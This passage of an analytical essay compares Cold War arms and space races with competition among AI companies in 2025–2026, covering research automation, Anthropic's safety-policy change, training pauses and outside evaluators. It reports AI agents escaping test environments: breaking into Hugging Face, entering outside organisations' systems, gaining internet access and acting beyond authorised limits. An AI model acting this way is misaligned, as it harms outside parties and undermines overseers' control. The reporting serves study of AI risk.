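The nuclear race also intensified when neither side was close to a new kind of bomb. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched the first satellites. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort, according to a CIA history (1975). During the 1960 election campaign John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for a "missile gap". *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence official's memoir, describes newspapers crediting the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers when the United States had none.

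The table gives American estimates of Soviet launchers. The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
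| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| All agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | 50 | 250 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number in 1961 at four, which would make the CIA's forecast almost forty times too high. Even the revised estimate was at least twice the true figure.

The agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union was building missiles about as fast as it could. By September 1961 they believed instead that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Compton had made a similar mistake in 1942, when he inferred what Germany was doing from what it could do. He also wanted a faster American programme, which his warning supported. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, likewise had a budget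 to defend, and it gave the highest estimates even after new evidence had persuaded the other agencies.

The American stockpile grew by about 3,500 warheads a year from 1956 to 1962, rising from 4,618 to 25,540. It then grew by about 1,100 a year until it peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The build-up therefore slowed after the United States discovered its mistake about the missile gap, but continued for another five years. The gap can explain only part of this pattern, because many of the warheads were for short-range weapons and the government had ordered some of them years earlier.

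A mistake of this kind could make an AI race peak at a time unrelated to either threshold. If one government wrongly believed that its rival had automated AI research, it might cut testing or prepare an attack before anyone had built transformative AI. The missile gap lasted about four years, until the United States got better information from spies, intercepted signals and photographs. If AI speeds up development, the race might be over before anyone could correct such an error.

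### The Moon race

In May 1961 Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to a peak of $5.2 billion in 1965, when it was 5.3 percent of federal spending, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. At the beginning of 1966 at least 420,000 people worked for NASA directly or indirectly, the Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) reported. Funding for the Moon programme itself rose further that year, from $2.6 billion to almost $3 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*.

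The landing came in July 1969, four years after the budget peaked. Staff numbers at the Florida launch centre peaked later than the budget, at 26,000 in 1968, because launches come at the end of a programme. In April 1969, less than three months before the landing, the centre's director told local leaders to expect cuts. The Nixon administration, worried about inflation, had cut the centre's planned budget from $455 million to $410 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*.

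Spending is a poor guide to when competitors are most tempted to give up safety, even in a race with one finish line. NASA's high spending in 1965 does not mean that it was under the most pressure that year, because, as in the Manhattan Project, designing and building the equipment cost more than the final months of using it. An AI developer might similarly spend most on data centres two years before a threshold, then face its hardest decisions about testing after construction spending had fallen.

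The landing also shows how a race can end. Everyone could see who had won, and *Budget of NASA*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the later loss of support partly to a belief that the Soviet threat in space had passed. The first AI developer to reach its target might still face pressure to race, because its rivals could dispute its win or claim that the real finish line was still ahead.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

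An atomic bomb can set off a hydrogen bomb but cannot design one, and the invention of the atomic bomb did not speed up research in general. The first hydrogen device was tested more than seven years after the first atomic bomb. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated engineering to superintelligence takes about a year.

This difference could strengthen either view. If the atomic bomb had made American research ten times faster, the United States would have done 40 years' worth of research in the four years before the first Soviet test, and the Soviet Union might never have been a serious competitor for the hydrogen bomb. If both countries had built atomic bombs within weeks of each other, the same acceleration would have made the second race much more urgent. The nuclear case can't show which outcome is more likely with AI, because the Soviet Union started four years behind and research never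 accelerated in this way.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions whether nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for AI. Electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich, but no country gained lasting dominance from them, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were unusual because a state either had them or did not. A country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI, much as America's rivals had somewhat less stealthy aircraft when it built the stealth bomber. The exception is an AI that improves itself extremely fast, but people would probably lose control of such a system, according to the essay.

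This is a good argument against assuming that the first transformative AI will necessarily decide the race. It is less useful for predicting competitive pressure, because competitors can race hard for an advantage that turns out to be small. Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb even though his advisers thought his existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. A modest lead in capability might also grow until it is decisive if automated research kept accelerating.

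Companies built and ran much of the Manhattan Project, but they worked under contract for a single customer, the government, and did not compete to sell bombs. When the war ended, the government needed less from them and spending collapsed. A company with the first transformative AI could sell it to millions of customers and spend the income on developing the next system. The lull of 1946 may therefore have no equivalent in AI, even if the first company to succeed has a long lead.

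## What has competition between AI companies looked like in 2025 and 2026?

By 2026, AI systems were doing a measurable share of the work of building new AI systems, so competition between companies that year is a partial test of the early-peak and late-peak views. How much it can show depends on how much of that work AI has taken over.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this goal a year earlier and judged by its own measurements that it had met it. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

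Before June, AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) worked fewer total hours than the staff in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Hours are a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend all night on an idea that a good researcher would quickly drop. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

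Anthropic reported on September 17 that, by its own measure, its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

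*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so Anthropic was using its own product to grade its own product. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once it moves from "collaborates" to "leads", and a modest improvement could move many tasks across that line at about the same time.

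Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Taken alone, that figure would suggest the takeover is nearly complete, while OpenAI's figure for planning would suggest it has hardly begun.

Outsiders can check little of this. In January, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported that the model had automated any key area of research. It would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone.

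### Why research does not yet speed itself up

In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, economists and AI researchers work out when AI progress would continue to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

- how much AI software improves when research effort increases, which is close to Forethought's r
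- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves

By the estimates the paper uses, making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The paper estimates that each point raises research productivity by around 9 percent, so research becomes about 1.8 times as productive. If software improves roughly in proportion to research, the next gain in efficiency is about 1.8-fold and the one after that about 1.4-fold, and the acceleration dies out. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point would need to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

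The 9 percent figure is a rough calculation from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Those reports vary widely, from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about four times in Anthropic's document on its Mythos model. The authors see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The lead author works at METR, so the estimate comes from outside the companies, but it depends on data the companies chose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

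AI in 2026 was therefore speeding up research that people still directed. This was at most the beginning of AI-accelerated development, so companies' behavior that year can't show how they would act in the final months of that development.

### Signs that pressure was rising

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total number of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading laboratories had doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Both fear of rivals and confidence in demand drive this growth, since a monopolist with millions of paying customers would also build data centres. The effect of racing is the difference between what the companies spend and what they would spend if they decided together, which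 is the comparison Gan makes. Nobody has measured that difference.

The companies were also closely matched. Stanford HAI (2026) reported a March ranking, based on people's votes for the better of two answers, in which Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. With that gap, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53 percent of the time. In the patent-race models, competitors put in the most effort when they are level.

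A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, is more direct evidence of pressure on safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

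This is close to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The timing is some evidence against the view that the race peaks during the push to superintelligence, because Anthropic gave up the commitment when Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research. However, the commitment never firmly bound Anthropic, which could rewrite its policy whenever it liked. Anthropic may have dropped the commitment because it expected it to start forcing pauses soon, in which case the change reflects pressure that the company expected later in the year.

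### The pauses

AI companies began to show restraint in the summer, after AI systems had got out of control during testing and training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems from test environments that should have been sealed. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet.

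After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in *Time*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

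OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how its use of computing power changed. The shutdown in July caused a sharp fall in reinforcement learning, but a later restriction had little effect on the total. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, while that for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, because researchers found other uses for the chips. A ban on training one kind of model may therefore slow work on that model without slowing the company much.

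OpenAI paused again after the September incident, this time stopping both training and internal use of its most capable models. Late that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a finished product costs more than briefly delaying training, especially if rivals can sell something similar.

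The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after cutting off internet access and fixing the weaknesses its own tests had found, and announced this on October 23. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

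### The calls to slow down

In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees admitted that no laboratory could slow down alone. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in early September. OpenAI had announced its research intern and repeated its 2028 target over the same weekend.

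On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

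Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that step. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei. But *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg recommended independent evaluators and advisers, and President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". A slowdown that preserved the current order would suit the companies at the top of the Stanford ranking better than Meta, which was not in the top four.

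The companies went on releasing models throughout. The release dates below come from 9to5Mac, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace and Altman agrees |
| September 20 | OpenAI's second pause begins |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
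| September 30 | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

Anthropic and Google each unveiled a model during OpenAI's 11-day pause. They must have done most of the training before the pause began, so the releases don't show that they used it to catch up. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a leader that delays by 11 days might lose part of one such period.

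The critic Gary Marcus had already questioned the sincerity of such appeals in June, when Anthropic raised the option of a pause. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he called this "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for the company's stock market listing and unlikely ever to lead to a pause. A company does risk little by calling for everyone to slow down if it expects others to refuse. But a company that wanted to slow down and could not do so alone, as in the RAND paper's prisoner's dilemma, would make the same call. Only actions that require some sacrifice can show whether a company is sincere, and by autumn Anthropic had taken a few.

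In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing five elements for legislation, including speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. He calls this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that assertion is wrong, slowing the race without changing where it leads would help much less than Amodei suggests.

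### Can outside evaluators make restraint visible?

Joint restraint depends on verification, so evaluators matter to the race as well as to safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six people. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can only require redactions in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

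Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from evaluators who argue that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short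 of the access Altman promised in September.

These arrangements would not yet let one company confirm that another had slowed down. METR publishes risk assessments, but Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive. To support a joint slowdown, evaluators would also have to report how much computing power each company was using and for what, including any it had moved from a restricted model to an unrestricted one.

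### What a pause reveals about pressure

A company pauses when the danger of continuing seems greater than the loss from delay. An outsider who sees the pause learns which was greater, but not how large either was. Suppose that in spring a two-week pause would reduce a company's expected winnings by 2, while continuing would risk a loss of 1, so the company continues. By summer the same pause would reduce expected winnings by 6, but an incident has shown that continuing risks a loss of 8, so the company pauses. Outsiders see the company hold back for the first time even though the pressure to continue has tripled.

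The pauses of 2026 have at least three possible explanations, and each should leave different traces.

| Why the company paused | What we would expect to see | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure was weak | Long pauses over minor faults, with chips left idle | Total computing power in use during each pause |
| It felt safely ahead | Longer pauses when its lead is larger | Its own estimate of its lead on the day it decided |
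| Danger outweighed pressure | Pauses that follow incidents and end soon after repairs | What managers knew, and which faults they left unrepaired |

OpenAI's behaviour best fits the explanation that it paused because of danger. Both pauses followed an incident, and training resumed soon after the company tightened its controls. Its researchers quickly found other work for the chips, which is hard to reconcile with weak competitive pressure. There is also little sign that OpenAI felt safely ahead, given how close the leading models were. But its estimate of its lead is private, and it may have known that its unreleased models were better than anything its rivals had.

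The danger that led companies to pause may have been to themselves rather than to the world. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have sued or stopped buying from it. If fear of lawsuits and lost customers caused the pauses, companies would have less reason to stop over a fault they could keep secret. Evaluators with full access could test this by comparing how companies responded to public and private incidents.

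Anthropic has published a figure that outsiders usually can't see, the share of effort that goes into safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power in its AI research, and about 12 percent of the part that AI itself drove. One week can't show a trend, and safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, as IT之家 notes. Monthly figures would show whether safety's share was falling as Claude took over more of the research.

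If the late-peak view is right, pauses should become rarer and shorter as each month of delay sets a company back further. OpenAI's second pause was three days shorter than its first, but it covered more activities, and two pauses are too few to show a trend. The growth in spending fits this view, as does Amodei's remark that faster progress has made the trade-offs more acute.

Heavy spending and weaker safety rules in 2026 would also fit the early-peak view if the first transformative AI was near. On that view, pressure eases only after someone has pulled well ahead, and nobody visibly had. So even if transformative AI has already arrived, as some people believe, the record doesn't refute the view. It would count against a simpler version, in which crossing the threshold is enough to calm the race.
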